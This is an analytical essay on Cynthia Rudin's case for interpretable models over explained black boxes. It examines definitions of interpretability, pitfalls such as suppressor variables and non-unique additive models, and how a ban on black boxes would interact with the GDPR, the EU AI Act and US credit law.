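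Which measure of size matters also depends on what someone wants to do with the model. Lipton distinguishes the size of the whole model from the work needed for one prediction. A tree with ten levels of yes-or-no questions can have 1,024 end points, but it classifies each person with at most ten questions. A defendant could check his own result in a minute or two, while an auditor checking how the tree treats everybody would have to read all 1,024 end points. In a linear model with 1,024 features, every feature can contribute to every prediction, so even the defendant would have to check them all.

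Being able to work through a model's calculations in a reasonable time, which Lipton calls simulatability, is only one of the three kinds of transparency that he describes. The other two are:

- Decomposability: every input, weight and step has an intuitive meaning of its own.
- Algorithmic transparency: people understand the training procedure well enough to prove, for example, that it will always reach a single best solution.

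A model can have one of these and lack another. Suppose an analyst compresses years of bank records into two abstract indices and builds a two-line points table from them. A borrower could add up the points but would not know what the indices measured. Lipton cites a case from his own research in which linear models had to lose decomposability to perform nearly as well as recurrent neural networks, which process sequences.

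This matters for the debate about accuracy because Rudin expects analysts to improve simple models by constructing better features. She asks for features that are naturally meaningful, so she would presumably reject the two-line table, but then she couldn't count its accuracy as evidence for interpretable models.

### Understandable to whom?

Readability also depends on the reader. In *On the Relationship Between Interpretability and Explainability in Machine Learning*, Leblanc (2023) follows Rudin in asking whether a person can understand a model's decisions just by looking at the model. He concludes that interpretability is a matter of opinion, since two people could form completely different ideas of how the same model works.

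The task matters too. Doshi-Velez and Kim suggest that users' needs vary with their time, their experience, whether they want to understand general patterns or one decision, and which part of the problem the designers failed to specify. A nurse at a bedside needs to understand a score quickly, while a scientist looking for patterns in genetic data may have days.

Rudin and colleagues reply that the same is true of predictive performance. Researchers measure it in many ways, such as accuracy, AUC or the share of alarms that are correct, and choose whichever suits the problem. Nobody thinks the lack of a single best measure makes performance meaningless, so Rudin and colleagues see no reason to expect a complete list of interpretability measures.

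The comparison is only partly successful. Two people who calculate a model's AUC on the same data will get the same number, and they will also agree on how many rules a list contains. But AUC directly measures how well a model ranks people, whereas the number of rules is a stand-in for how well people understand the list. Somebody has to check that the stand-in works. Doshi-Velez and Kim describe three ways to evaluate interpretability:

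- Application-grounded: specialists use the model for their real work, as when doctors diagnose patients with its help.
- Human-grounded: ordinary people do a simplified task, such as predicting the model's output or naming a change that would alter it.
- Functionally grounded: researchers calculate a substitute measure, such as sparsity, without involving any users.

Doshi-Velez and Kim consider the substitute measures most appropriate once experiments with people have shown that a class of models is interpretable. Programs like CORELS and RiskSLIM optimise such measures, but comprehension experiments have had mixed results and have hardly covered rule lists or points tables. Doshi-Velez and Kim also ask how to compare a model that uses few features with one that uses few prototypes. The two counts can't be compared directly, because nobody knows how many lines of a points table are as easy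 to understand as one picture of a blue jay's wing.

The word "interpretable" is still useful, just as "heavy" is useful even though whether a suitcase is heavy depends on who has to carry it and how far. But a claim about interpretability is incomplete until it specifies a reader and a purpose. Ustun and Rudin's seizure score meets this requirement, since they designed it for physicians on a ward and accepted the physicians' limit of four inputs.

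### Could Rudin's thesis turn out to be false?

A more serious problem is that Rudin's definition of an interpretable model is too broad. Suppose a lender trains a neural network with a million weights and constrains it only so that a higher income never lowers an applicant's score. Rudin counts such constraints as domain knowledge, so the network meets her definition. But it is also a black box by her definition, because it is too complicated for any human to comprehend.

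The later survey by Rudin and colleagues closes part of this gap by requiring that the constraints make the model, its predictions or the data easier for humans to understand. But it also widens the definition, because the model itself can remain obscure if the predictions or the data are easier to understand.

The breadth of the term "interpretable" matters because Rudin's main premise is that an interpretable model can match the best black box on most high-stakes problems. If a points table is less accurate than the black box, a defender of the premise can, in good faith, offer an additive model with 48 curves, and if that also falls short, an additive model with grids for pairs of features, and then a network with a layer of named concepts. One of these will probably match the black box's accuracy, and if they all count as interpretable, it is hard to imagine a result that would refute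 the premise.

Rudin's best defence is that particular claims can be tested and proved wrong even if the general one is vague. Once doctors have asked for a table with at most four inputs and whole-number points, RiskSLIM can find the best such table for the training data. If a black box then predicts clearly better for new patients, no table of the kind the doctors wanted has matched it. The general premise could face a similar test if someone chose a set of problems and stated the constraints for each before measuring accuracy. Lipton asks for essentially this when he says that any claim about interpretability should fix a specific definition. By that standard, a study showing that additive models are accurate is not evidence about points tables.

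### What a readable model leaves out

Leblanc objects to treating interpretable models and explanations as alternatives. He thinks each makes up for weaknesses in the other, and that people should explain interpretable models too.

One of his arguments uses Anscombe's quartet, four small data sets that the statistician Francis Anscombe published in 1973. Each has 11 points, and a linear regression on any of them gives almost exactly the same model:

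y = 3 + 0.5x

Yet the four data sets look very different when plotted. In the first, the points scatter around the line. In the second, they follow a smooth curve that the line misses. In the third, all but one of the points lie exactly on a less steep line, and the outlier pulls the regression line away from them. In the fourth, ten points have the same value of x, so the slope depends entirely on the eleventh. Someone who reads only the formula can't tell which data set it came from or whether it is a sensible summary.

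This is a good reason to look at the data, but it doesn't show that the formula needs explaining. Anyone can see exactly how the formula turns x into a prediction, even without knowing how well it fits the world. A post-hoc explanation, such as a SHAP value, would also be the same for all four data sets whenever x had the same value and average.

Leblanc's other examples are stronger because they concern the model itself. A formula doesn't show which feature matters most overall, which training records influenced it most, or what change would reverse a decision. In the five-line scoring system for released prisoners, for example, every line is worth one point, but a line that applies to half the prisoners affects many more scores than one that applies to 2% of them. The table doesn't show how many people each line applies to, so someone has to calculate that, and the result is a useful summary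 of an interpretable model.

Such summaries are also safer when people can check them against the model. Leblanc mentions that TreeSHAP, a fast version of SHAP for decision trees, can give a non-zero number to a feature that has no influence on the prediction. If TreeSHAP gave such a number to gender, someone with one small tree could see that the tree never uses gender and ignore the number. Someone with 500 large trees couldn't easily check this and might believe the number.

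For a linear model, the check is a single multiplication. If the program treats features as independent, the SHAP value is:

SHAP value = weight × (this case's value − average value)

Suppose a model adds $350,000 for each bathroom and the average apartment has 1.5 bathrooms. An apartment with three bathrooms should then have a SHAP value of $525,000 for that feature. If the number is different, somebody made a mistake or used a different definition.

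Leblanc supports his case with reasoning and other researchers' findings. He ran no experiment, so he asks others to test it. His case is still convincing within those limits, and it does little to weaken Rudin's argument. She objects to explanations that stand in for a model nobody can read. Leblanc's explanations accompany a model that people can read, and he thinks this makes them more trustworthy.

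### Explaining and then interpreting

The philosophers Erasmus, Brunet and Fisher nearly reverse Rudin's vocabulary in *What is Interpretability?* (2020). They argue that even the largest neural network is already explainable but lacks an explanation people can understand.

Their example is a network that classifies mammograms by breast density, a risk factor for cancer. Its developers trained it on 41,479 images, and in clinical use radiologists agreed with its choice among four categories 90% of the time. To explain one classification, someone could list every weight in the network, the numbers that represent the image and the rule that the most probable category wins. The classification can be deduced from these premises. That fits a standard philosophical account of scientific explanation, in which people explain an event by deducing it from laws and observed facts.

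The explanation would be far too long for anyone to grasp, but Erasmus and colleagues say it would still be an explanation, just as a valid deduction stays valid when premises are added. Complexity reduces only understanding, which depends on the person. They therefore define interpretation as turning one explanation into another that is easier to understand. By their definition, LIME and SHAP are ways of interpreting a network.

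Erasmus and colleagues would agree that a patient who received the list of weights would learn nothing from it. On their account, Rudin's problem remains, but as the lack of an understandable explanation. Their account also doesn't help with a secret model, since outsiders could not list its weights. But it shows that people who speak of a trade-off between accuracy and explainability mean one between accuracy and understanding.

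They also distinguish two ways of simplifying an explanation. An interpretation may only approximate the original explanation, or it may cover fewer cases and be exact for those. They give the example of a network that has learned to output the absolute value of a number, so that both 3 and −3 produce 3. Someone who cares only about positive inputs can replace "outputs the absolute value" with "outputs the number unchanged", which is simpler and correct for every positive number.

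Rudin puts all explanations of a trained black box in one category. The absolute-value example suggests that exact explanations of limited scope belong in a different category from approximations, even if both are produced after training.

### Pursuing the aims directly

The philosopher Maya Krishnan rejects the search for a better definition. In *Against Interpretability* (2020), she argues that interpretability is not a single problem and that people want it as a means to other goals, such as fairness, safety or reliable predictions, which they can often pursue directly. According to Erasmus and colleagues, she thinks that focusing on definitions makes people overlook every remedy except greater transparency.

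ProPublica tested the fairness of COMPAS by measuring its error rates for black and white defendants, without knowing its formula. Leblanc points out that reading a model shows exactly how it uses each feature, but that people need statistics about its outputs to find out whom it disadvantages.

The direct approach works if people know what to test. Doshi-Velez and Kim argue that the need for interpretability arises when people don't know, because nobody has fully specified the goal. They distinguish this from ordinary uncertainty. Engineers can quantify the uncertainty in an estimate of a missile's position and plan for it, but they can't do that for a danger nobody thought of.

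Lipton describes a case from a 2015 study in which a model that predicted whether patients with pneumonia would die gave a lower risk to those who also had asthma. The pattern was real, because hospitals had treated patients with asthma more aggressively and more of them survived. A test on held-out records would have confirmed the model's accuracy. But if a hospital had used the model to decide who needed urgent care, patients with asthma would have lost the treatment that had kept them alive. With a black box, somebody could have tested the effect of asthma by changing that one feature, but only after suspecting that it mattered. A doctor who read a list of the model's effects would have seen this one without already suspecting it.

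Krishnan's criticism is therefore strongest when people can state their aim precisely and measure it. It is weaker for troubleshooting, where people read a model to find out what to measure. It is weakest for a defendant who wants to check the court's arithmetic, because he wants to see the calculation itself and no other test could replace that. Erasmus and colleagues also reply that other remedies are no reason to leave the word undefined.

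### A weight for pure noise

A person can read every number in a model correctly and still draw a false conclusion. In 2014, Haufe and colleagues described how this can happen with models that decode brain recordings.

Suppose that one sensor picks up a signal from the brain mixed with electrical noise, while a second sensor picks up only the noise. The first reading is x1 = signal + noise, and the second is x2 = noise. The model has to estimate the signal, y. If the signal and the noise are each either 1 or −1 and are unrelated, there are four equally common cases:

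| Signal (y) | x2 (noise only) | x1 (signal + noise) | x1 − x2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| 1 | −1 | 0 | 1 |
| −1 | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| −1 | −1 | −2 | −1 |

The best model is y = x1 − x2, which is right every time, and it would be hard to find a more transparent one. x2 has nothing to do with the signal, since it is 1 in half the cases where the signal is 1 and in half the cases where the signal is −1. But its weight is −1, equal in size to the weight of x1, so a reader might wrongly conclude that the second sensor measures brain activity that goes down when the signal goes up.

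The model uses x2 to subtract the noise from x1. Without x2, no model could distinguish the two middle rows, since x1 is 0 in both. The weight on x2 is therefore correct, but it means only that a higher x2 goes with a lower signal among cases with the same x1. Statisticians call a feature like x2 a suppressor variable.

Real models can mislead in similar ways. In Lipton's example, a linear model of flu risk may give vaccination a positive or negative weight depending on whether the model also includes old age, infancy and weak immunity. If the people most at risk are also the most likely to get vaccinated, a model without those features could make the vaccine look harmful.

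Neither example is a reason to prefer a black box with explanations. For the first row of the table, SHAP would assign +2 to x1 and −1 to x2, and the reader would make the same mistake. Rudin also says that her kind of explanation describes how a model works, not how the world works. But people who praise a model for being readable don't always add that warning, and it doesn't appear in the model itself.

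### Curves that share the credit

The model in the sensor example at least has only one correct set of weights, whereas an additive model can have many sets of curves that give exactly the same predictions.

The simplest reason is that only the sum matters. Zhang and colleagues point out that for any constant Δ:

f1(x1) + f2(x2) = [f1(x1) + Δ] + [f2(x2) − Δ]

Someone could raise the whole curve for age by one point and lower the whole curve for prior arrests by one point without changing anybody's score. Some software prevents this by requiring every curve to average zero.

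Related features cause a more stubborn problem. In the extreme case, two features are identical. Suppose that in a court's records the number of charges always equals the number of case files. These two models then give the same log-odds for every person in the data:

- 0.2 × charges + 0 × files
- 0.5 × charges − 0.3 × files

For someone with ten of each, both models give 2.0. Yet case files have no effect in the first model and appear to reduce the risk considerably in the second. If real features are closely related but not identical, the two models will make nearly the same predictions, and small chance differences in training may determine which one the court gets.

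Here the models classify people in the same way and differ only in their stated reasons. This is separate from a known difficulty for Rudin, which is that equally accurate models can classify people differently. A defendant could receive a faithful account of the court's calculation and still object that the reasons in it are arbitrary. One answer is to remove one of the two features, but Zhang and colleagues note that the data can't show which to keep. They prefer to show experts several good models and let them choose using their knowledge of the subject.

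Terms for pairs of features add another trap. Zhang and colleagues consider this function:

f = min(x1, x2) − 0.1 × x1 − 0.1 × x2

When x1 is smaller than x2, raising x1 increases the output, because the term for the pair, min(x1, x2), outweighs the downward slope of the separate term for x1. For example, if x1 is 2 and x2 is 5, the output is 2 − 0.2 − 0.5 = 1.3, and raising x1 to 3 increases it to 2.2. Someone who looked only at the separate terms for x1 and x2, which both slope downwards, would expect the output to fall. Training methods can limit this problem by keeping effects that belong in the separate curves out of the pair terms, but a reader still has to look at all the terms together.

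Zhang and colleagues conclude that researchers should be more cautious about calling additive models interpretable or suitable for safety-critical uses. This caution is reasonable for readers who hope to learn about the world from the curves, but the curves together still show exactly how the model computes a score.

### Copied from the calculation or fitted to the results

Most of these objections concern what people can understand or what they may conclude about the world. They do not challenge another part of Rudin's distinction, between an account that is the model's own computation and one that is a separate approximation of it.

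| Account | Relation to the model's computation | Can a person follow it? |
|---|---|---|
| The five-line scoring system | It is the computation | Yes |
| All the weights of a large neural network | They define the computation | No |
| One defendant's path through a tree with 1,024 end points | It is the part of the computation that applied to him | Yes |
| A counterfactual that a lender found by rerunning a black box | It is a true fact about the outputs | Yes |
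| A surrogate's rules for a black box | They imitate the outputs | Yes |

Rudin's word "interpretable" combines the last two columns, and separating them makes several of the disputes easier to settle. Whether a person can follow an account is a matter of degree and depends on the reader's knowledge and the purpose. Regardless of these factors, a surrogate's rules are not the black box's computation, no matter how clear they are or how often they give the same output. A defendant who sees his path through the decision tree can misunderstand it, but the path contains only the tests used to make his prediction.

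The table also shows that it doesn't matter when somebody produces the account. If a program extracts the defendant's path long after training, as Sokol and Vogt suggested for very large trees, the result is a post-hoc explanation on a strict reading of Rudin's terms. But it has none of the faults she attributes to such explanations, because the program copies the path from the model.

For the same reason, constraining a model's form is a way to make it interpretable, but it does not define the distinction. If researchers in mechanistic interpretability recovered the complete computation of an ordinary network in a form that people could read, the network would count as interpretable even though nobody designed it to be. Rudin makes nearly the same point when she argues that a completely faithful explanation would make the original model interpretable. For now, constraining the form in advance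 is the more dependable way to get a computation that people can follow.

Some cases still fall between the two sides. A network with a layer of named concepts shows the last step of its computation exactly but leaves the earlier steps obscure. A counterfactual is true but doesn't describe the computation. Even so, people can state and check these differences. A court that receives an explanation can ask whether the program copied it from the calculation or fitted it to the results, and that question has an answer even if experts disagree about what "interpretable" means.

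## Should black boxes be barred from high-stakes decisions?

A legislator who accepts Rudin's argument could restrict which models courts, hospitals and lenders may use. Rudin suggests two possible rules:

- A ban: for certain high-stakes decisions, no organisation may use a black box if an interpretable model performs equally well.
- A reporting duty: an organisation that introduces a black box must also report how accurate interpretable methods are.

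Rudin expects the ban to stop companies from selling recidivism scores and possibly credit scores. She says selling a black box could count as false advertising if an equally accurate interpretable model exists. The reporting duty is weaker, but she thinks it might have a similar effect. Organisations would have to try interpretable methods, and a careless attempt would expose them to criticism.

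The ban applies only when an interpretable model performs as well as the black box. It allows a black box that is two points more accurate, even where that difference hardly matters. The reporting duty is more useful in that case, because a court or hospital would learn the size of the gap and could decide whether the extra accuracy justifies using a model nobody can read.

### Searching for an alternative

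Rudin wants the organisation that sells or uses the black box to be responsible for checking that no equally accurate interpretable model exists. But a company that sells a black box would prefer not to find one, and failing to find one is weak evidence that none exists. Even the proof that CORELS provides can't rule out an equally accurate additive model, or a rule list with a feature that nobody thought to construct.

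Taken literally, the ban also applies whenever an alternative exists, even if nobody has found it, so a lender could be breaking the law without any way of knowing. It would be fairer to apply the ban only when an alternative has been published, and to give organisations time to switch.

Outsiders could do some of the searching. Angelino and colleagues found their rule lists in records that ProPublica had published, but banks and hospitals can't publish their customers' and patients' files. A regulator could instead keep the records and test any model that outsiders submit. This would also make the reporting duty more effective. Rudin complains that researchers who promote a new method have an incentive to tune its competitors badly, and a company reporting on alternatives to its own product has the same incentive. Critics could hardly detect bad tuning without access to the data.

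### What counts as equal accuracy?

Suppose that a regulator tests a lender's black box and a points table on the same 1,000 past applicants. These are invented results:

| | Points table right | Points table wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Black box right | 760 | 60 |
| Black box wrong | 50 | 130 |

The black box is right for about 82% of applicants and the points table for about 81%. With so few cases, the true difference could plausibly be from 1.1 percentage points in the table's favour to 3.1 in the black box's favour (a 95% confidence interval).

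The outcome therefore depends on who has to prove what. If the lender must prove that its black box is more accurate, the lender cannot do so and has to use the table. If the regulator must prove that the table is at most one point worse, the regulator cannot do so and the lender keeps the black box. Rudin's wording suggests that the lender should have to prove its case.

With 10,000 applicants and the same proportions, the plausible range narrows to between 0.4 and 1.6 points in the black box's favour, and the lender succeeds. A large bank could keep a black box that a small one would have to give up, even though the gap in accuracy is the same. To prevent this, the law would have to specify how large an advantage justifies a black box and how to measure performance, since one model can have the higher AUC while the other makes fewer errors.

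### Who decides what is interpretable?

Under the ban, a company benefits if its own model counts as interpretable. Rudin's definition is so broad that a lender could claim the ban doesn't apply to a huge neural network with a single constraint on its form. But under a very narrow definition, such as one that counted only tables with four inputs, few black boxes would have an equally accurate interpretable alternative, and the ban would rarely apply.

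Rudin wants a broad definition that people adapt to each field. A regulator could adapt it by asking the people who will read the model what they need, then setting the form the model may take before anyone measures accuracy. The doctors who limited the seizure score to four inputs did roughly this for one hospital.

Some defenders of black boxes also argue that people would game a model they could read. Rudin replies that a system people can game was probably badly designed. Improving a credit score should require becoming more creditworthy, so a borrower who pays off debts to raise her score has done what the lender wanted. This reply is convincing for debts, and for features like age that people can't change, but less convincing for features that only correlate with low risk. If a lender gave points for having a landline, people could install one without becoming any more likely to repay.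 The lender would have to drop such features, which might make its model less accurate.

### Medicines that nobody understood

A ban makes sense only if people lose something important when they rely on a model they can't read. Some philosophers deny this for models that have passed good tests. Grote (2023), in *The Allure of Simplicity*, calls their view reliabilism and credits the philosopher Alex John London with first stating it, in 2019. London's argument runs roughly as follows:

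1. Medical knowledge of causes is incomplete. Doctors prescribed aspirin for about 70 years before anyone discovered how it relieves pain.
2. Doctors still have good reason to use a treatment if trials show that it helps patients.
3. Theories about why a treatment should work are weaker evidence than trials, because they are often wrong.
4. A black box should have to meet the same standard as other treatments, and if it does, its opacity is acceptable.

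The best test is a randomised trial, in which chance decides which patients' doctors use the model. The two groups of patients then differ only by chance in age, illness and other ways, so a clear difference in their later health is probably due to the model.

This is a stricter standard than accuracy on held-out records. A model can detect more disease without making anyone healthier, for example if no treatment exists or if doctors ignore its warnings. Grote praises London for insisting on results that matter to patients. An interpretable model would have to meet this standard too, and the accuracy comparisons that support Rudin don't show that it would do so.

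Juan Manuel Durán and Karin Jongsma defended another version of reliabilism in 2021. They argue that four things can justify a doctor's trust in a model: checks that it works as intended, tests of its robustness, its record of successes and failures in earlier use, and expert knowledge. They accept that transparency may help but doubt that it is enough by itself. Grote finds the conditions sensible but too vague, since Durán and Jongsma don't say how accurate or robust a medical model has to be. He adds that under their formal definition, a model could count as reliable even if it is only slightly better than a poor one.

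Elizabeth Holm, a materials scientist, made a less sweeping case in *In Defense of the Black Box* (2019). She argued that a black box can be worth using if a wrong answer does little harm compared with the value of a right one, or if it gives the best results available. Rudin could accept both conditions, because her ban doesn't apply to low-stakes decisions or to a black box that outperforms every interpretable model. London's argument does conflict with her position, because it implies that a well-tested black box is acceptable even when an interpretable model is just as good.

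### When conditions change

Grote's main objection to London is that the results of a drug trial generalize to other hospitals better than the results of a model trial. If the trial included the right kinds of patients, doctors can often expect a drug to have a similar effect elsewhere. But a model may fail even at another hospital in the same city because the staff there label their records differently or use another type of camera.

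One of his examples is a model that detects diabetic eye disease. It outperformed specialists during development, but when a hospital in Thailand used it, it could not grade many of the photographs because of poor lighting. In another case, researchers examined models that diagnosed Covid-19 from chest X-rays and found that many relied on text printed on the image, the edges of the picture or the position of the patient's shoulders.

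Neither example shows that an interpretable model would have done better. Dark photographs are a problem for any image model, and the staff in Thailand could notice that the model wasn't working without interpreting it. The Covid-19 models support Grote's argument better, because they scored well in tests and their fault was hidden. But researchers found that fault even though the models were black boxes, and a prototype network can also rely on hidden clues, such as traces of image compression.

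A defender of London can reply that hospitals should test a model again whenever conditions change. They would first have to notice the change, and a readable model makes that easier. Court staff who use the five-line scoring system know that it depends only on age and arrests, so they have an obvious reason to check the scores if the police start recording arrests differently. With the invented 500-tree ensemble, they would have to watch for changes in 48 features without knowing which matter most. The best evidence would come from both testing the model locally and reading it to find out what to monitor.

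### One patient, one defendant

Even a perfect trial measures an average. If a model is right about 95% of patients, the trial doesn't reveal whether a particular patient is among the other 5%. Grote also worries that London's view leaves doctors with little to do but defer to the model. He distinguishes two situations:

- The model is about as good as the doctor, as when it serves as a second reader of mammograms. The doctor has her own opinion of the image, so a disagreement gives her a reason to look again.
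- The model is much better than the doctor, as when it predicts kidney failure from a large number of health records. The doctor can't easily form an independent opinion.

Doctors would benefit most from a readable model in the second situation. But the model is often so much better there because it combines more predictors than a person can track, and this also makes a short, accurate model harder to find.

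The comparison with medicines is weakest in courts. A patient takes a medicine for her own benefit and can refuse it, whereas a defendant can't refuse a risk score, which the court may use against him. If he claims that a clerk entered the wrong number of arrests, good results from testing the model don't address his claim. He needs to see the data the court entered and have his score recalculated with the correct number, and the court could do both with a well-tested black box. If he argues instead that the model gives too much weight to his age, rerunning it will help only a little, because he would need to know how the model treats age in general.

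### Distrusting explanations without preferring simple models

Rudin's criticism of post-hoc explanations doesn't by itself lead to her conclusion, and some researchers who share the criticism reach a different conclusion. Babic, Gerke and colleagues warned doctors against such explanations in *Beware Explanations from AI in Health Care* (2021). Grote lists these researchers among the supporters of interpretable models, but he also reports their advice to focus on whether a model is safe and effective. In *The False Hope of Current Approaches to Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Health Care* (2021), Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam argue that current methods can't reassure a doctor about a decision for an individual patient. They recommend thorough testing, including on data from other hospitals.

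Someone who considers the explanations worthless can therefore either replace the black box or test it and do without explanations. Rudin would reply that if an interpretable model is equally accurate, the hospital can test it just as thoroughly and also read it. Her reply works whenever such a model exists, but there may be none for some medical images. In those cases, Rudin could agree with Ghassemi and colleagues on using a well-tested black box.

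### Simple models in medicine

Grote conditionally supports interpretable models. Opacity in medicine concerns him for two practical reasons. It makes it harder to judge whether a model will work elsewhere, and harder for doctors to know when to overrule it. He thinks interpretable design is the most promising way to deal with both problems, but he distinguishes a strong version from a moderate one. The strong version uses regression models and decision trees, which he considers unlikely to match the best neural networks on images. The moderate version adds readable parts to a neural network, as ProtoPNet does.

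Grote's main example is a 2021 study by Barnett, Rudin and colleagues of a prototype network that estimates whether a lump on a mammogram is malignant. Radiologists had marked the edges of lumps on some training images, and training penalised the network for using other parts of the picture. He reports that the network's AUC was about 0.07 below the radiologists' 0.91.

He describes this as close, but an AUC of 0.84 means the network ranks 16% of pairs wrongly, compared with 9% for the radiologists, which is nearly 80% more errors. A regulator couldn't use this comparison to apply Rudin's ban anyway, because the ban depends on how the network compares with a black box. Grote considers that question open, and says researchers still have to find out whether such networks reduce doctors' mistakes.

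If interpretable models are less accurate, Grote thinks the choice may depend on values. He would rather have a model that works consistently in many hospitals than one that does very well in some and fails badly in others. Most doctors would probably agree, but this preference favors interpretable models only if they are more consistent. Grote gives reasons to expect that they are, such as evidence that the best-scoring medical models often score higher partly because of the peculiarities of one benchmark, though only tests in several hospitals could establish it.

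### European data-protection law

None of the laws described here contains Rudin's ban or her reporting duty. They give people rights to information about a decision, or about the system behind it, and leave organisations free to choose the model.

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts decisions that are based solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly serious effects. The people affected can ask for "meaningful information about the logic involved". In 2019 Rudin objected that it was unclear whether an explanation had to be accurate, complete or faithful to the model. The EU's highest court partly answered this question on 27 February 2025, in a case about the credit-scoring company Dun & Bradstreet Austria.

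A mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract costing €10 a month because of an automated credit assessment. An Austrian court had already found, in a final decision, that Dun & Bradstreet had not given her enough information. The customer then went to another court to have that decision enforced, and this second court asked the EU court what the company had to disclose. The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Automated credit assessment* (2025), a press release, summarises the answer:

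- The company must describe the procedure and principles "actually applied", so that the customer can understand which of her data it used and how.
- It may be appropriate to tell her how far different data would have changed the result.
- Merely handing over an algorithm is not enough, because that is neither concise nor intelligible.
- If the company claims that the information contains trade secrets, it must show the information to a regulator or court, which then decides how much the customer may see. National law may not exclude access to trade secrets as a general rule.

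The words "actually applied" should exclude some post-hoc explanations. The hypothetical surrogate that explained refusals by whether people rented their homes would fail despite its 90% fidelity, because it describes a procedure the lender never used. A counterfactual that the lender found by rerunning the model is much safer, and the court suggests something similar. An attribution could also be acceptable if it correctly identified the data the model used, though a bare list of SHAP values would hardly explain how the model used that data.

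The ruling does not favour interpretable models. A company can comply by using a black box and explaining it well, but not by publishing a complicated formula without comment. Still, the five-line scoring system would make compliance easy, because a short letter could state every input, its points and the result. The ruling also limits secrecy more than complexity, since a company can no longer refuse a request simply by calling its formula a trade secret, although the customer herself may still never see the formula.

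### The EU AI Act

The GDPR's rules on automated decisions don't apply when a loan officer looks at a score and then makes up her own mind. Article 86 of the EU AI Act can apply, because it covers decisions made "on the basis of the output" of certain high-risk systems. The person affected can ask for an explanation of the system's role and of the main elements of the decision if it has legal or similarly serious effects that they consider harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights.

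Article 86 applies only to uses that the Act lists as high-risk, other than critical infrastructure. Leaseurope, which represents the leasing industry, notes that assessing people's creditworthiness is one of these high-risk uses. AI inside a medical device falls under a different part of the Act, so a patient whose scan the device misread could not rely on Article 86.

Article 13 requires developers to make high-risk systems transparent enough for the organisations using them, rather than the people affected, to interpret the output and use it appropriately. Developers must also supply instructions. "Interpret" here is closer to NIST's meaning than to Rudin's. A developer might comply by explaining what a score of 8 means, how accurate the system is and when it tends to fail, without making the calculation readable.

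A post-hoc explanation could therefore help satisfy both articles, and neither gives preference to interpretable models. Article 86 may require less information about the model than the GDPR ruling does, because a lender could perhaps explain the system's role by saying that the score was one of three things the loan officer considered. How much detail the "main elements" of a decision must include is open to interpretation. An explanation that gave a false reason would be hard to defend as meaningful.

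The high-risk rules were originally due to apply from 2 August 2026. The European Parliament and Council of the EU's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) postponed many of them because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. The amendments took effect on 27 July 2026, as Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules* (2026) reports. The dates are now:

| Rule | Systems | Applies from |
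|---|---|---|
| Article 13 | Listed uses, such as credit scoring | 2 December 2027 |
| Article 13 | AI in regulated products, such as medical devices | 2 August 2028 |
| Article 86 | Listed uses except critical infrastructure | 2 August 2026, but see below |

The amendments did not change Article 86, so it formally began to apply in August 2026. But it covers only high-risk systems, and the rules that classify systems as high-risk don't apply until December 2027. Article 86 will therefore probably have little or no effect before then, though a court could decide otherwise.

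Older systems have a further exemption. The Act's high-risk rules will not apply to a lender's credit model already in use before 2 December 2027 unless its design changes significantly after that date. Public authorities must bring their older systems into compliance by 2 August 2030. If a private lender replaced an old black box with an interpretable model in 2028, the new model would fall under the rules, while a competitor's unchanged black box would stay exempt, although the GDPR would still apply to both. The exemption gives lenders a small incentive to keep their black boxes, which is the opposite of what Rudin recommends.

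### Refusing credit in the United States

American lenders had to give reasons for refusing credit long before machine learning became common. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, a lender that turns down an application must state the specific reasons or tell the applicant that she can ask for them. Under Regulation B, which implements the Act, it is not enough for the lender to say that she failed to reach the required score. According to the official commentary, the reasons must accurately describe the factors the lender considered, but the lender need not explain how or why a factor counted against her.

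The commentary describes one acceptable way to find the reasons when a lender uses a scoring system. The lender compares the applicant's points for each factor with the average points of people who only just qualified:

shortfall = (average points of people who just qualified) − (this applicant's points)

If people who just qualified average 25 points for income and 12 for credit history, and the applicant has 10 and 5, her shortfalls are 15 and 7. Income is then the main reason and credit history the second. For a points table, each shortfall is the feature's SHAP value with the sign reversed, provided SHAP treats the features as independent and uses those people's average as its baseline.

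A lender with a black box has no separate points to compare, so it needs a post-hoc method to choose the reasons. The law allows this if the reasons are accurate. The surrogate that gave renting as the reason would also fail this requirement. SHAP doesn't show how features combine, but that matters less here because the lender only has to name the main factors. But when LIME and SHAP rank the factors differently, the lender must decide which ranking gives the principal reasons, and it may struggle to defend that choice if the applicant challenges it.

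American credit law makes an interpretable model attractive but does not require one. With a points table or a set of refusal rules, the lender can read the reasons for a refusal directly from the calculation. The law still doesn't help an applicant who wants to know whether the lender could have used an equally accurate model that would have approved her.
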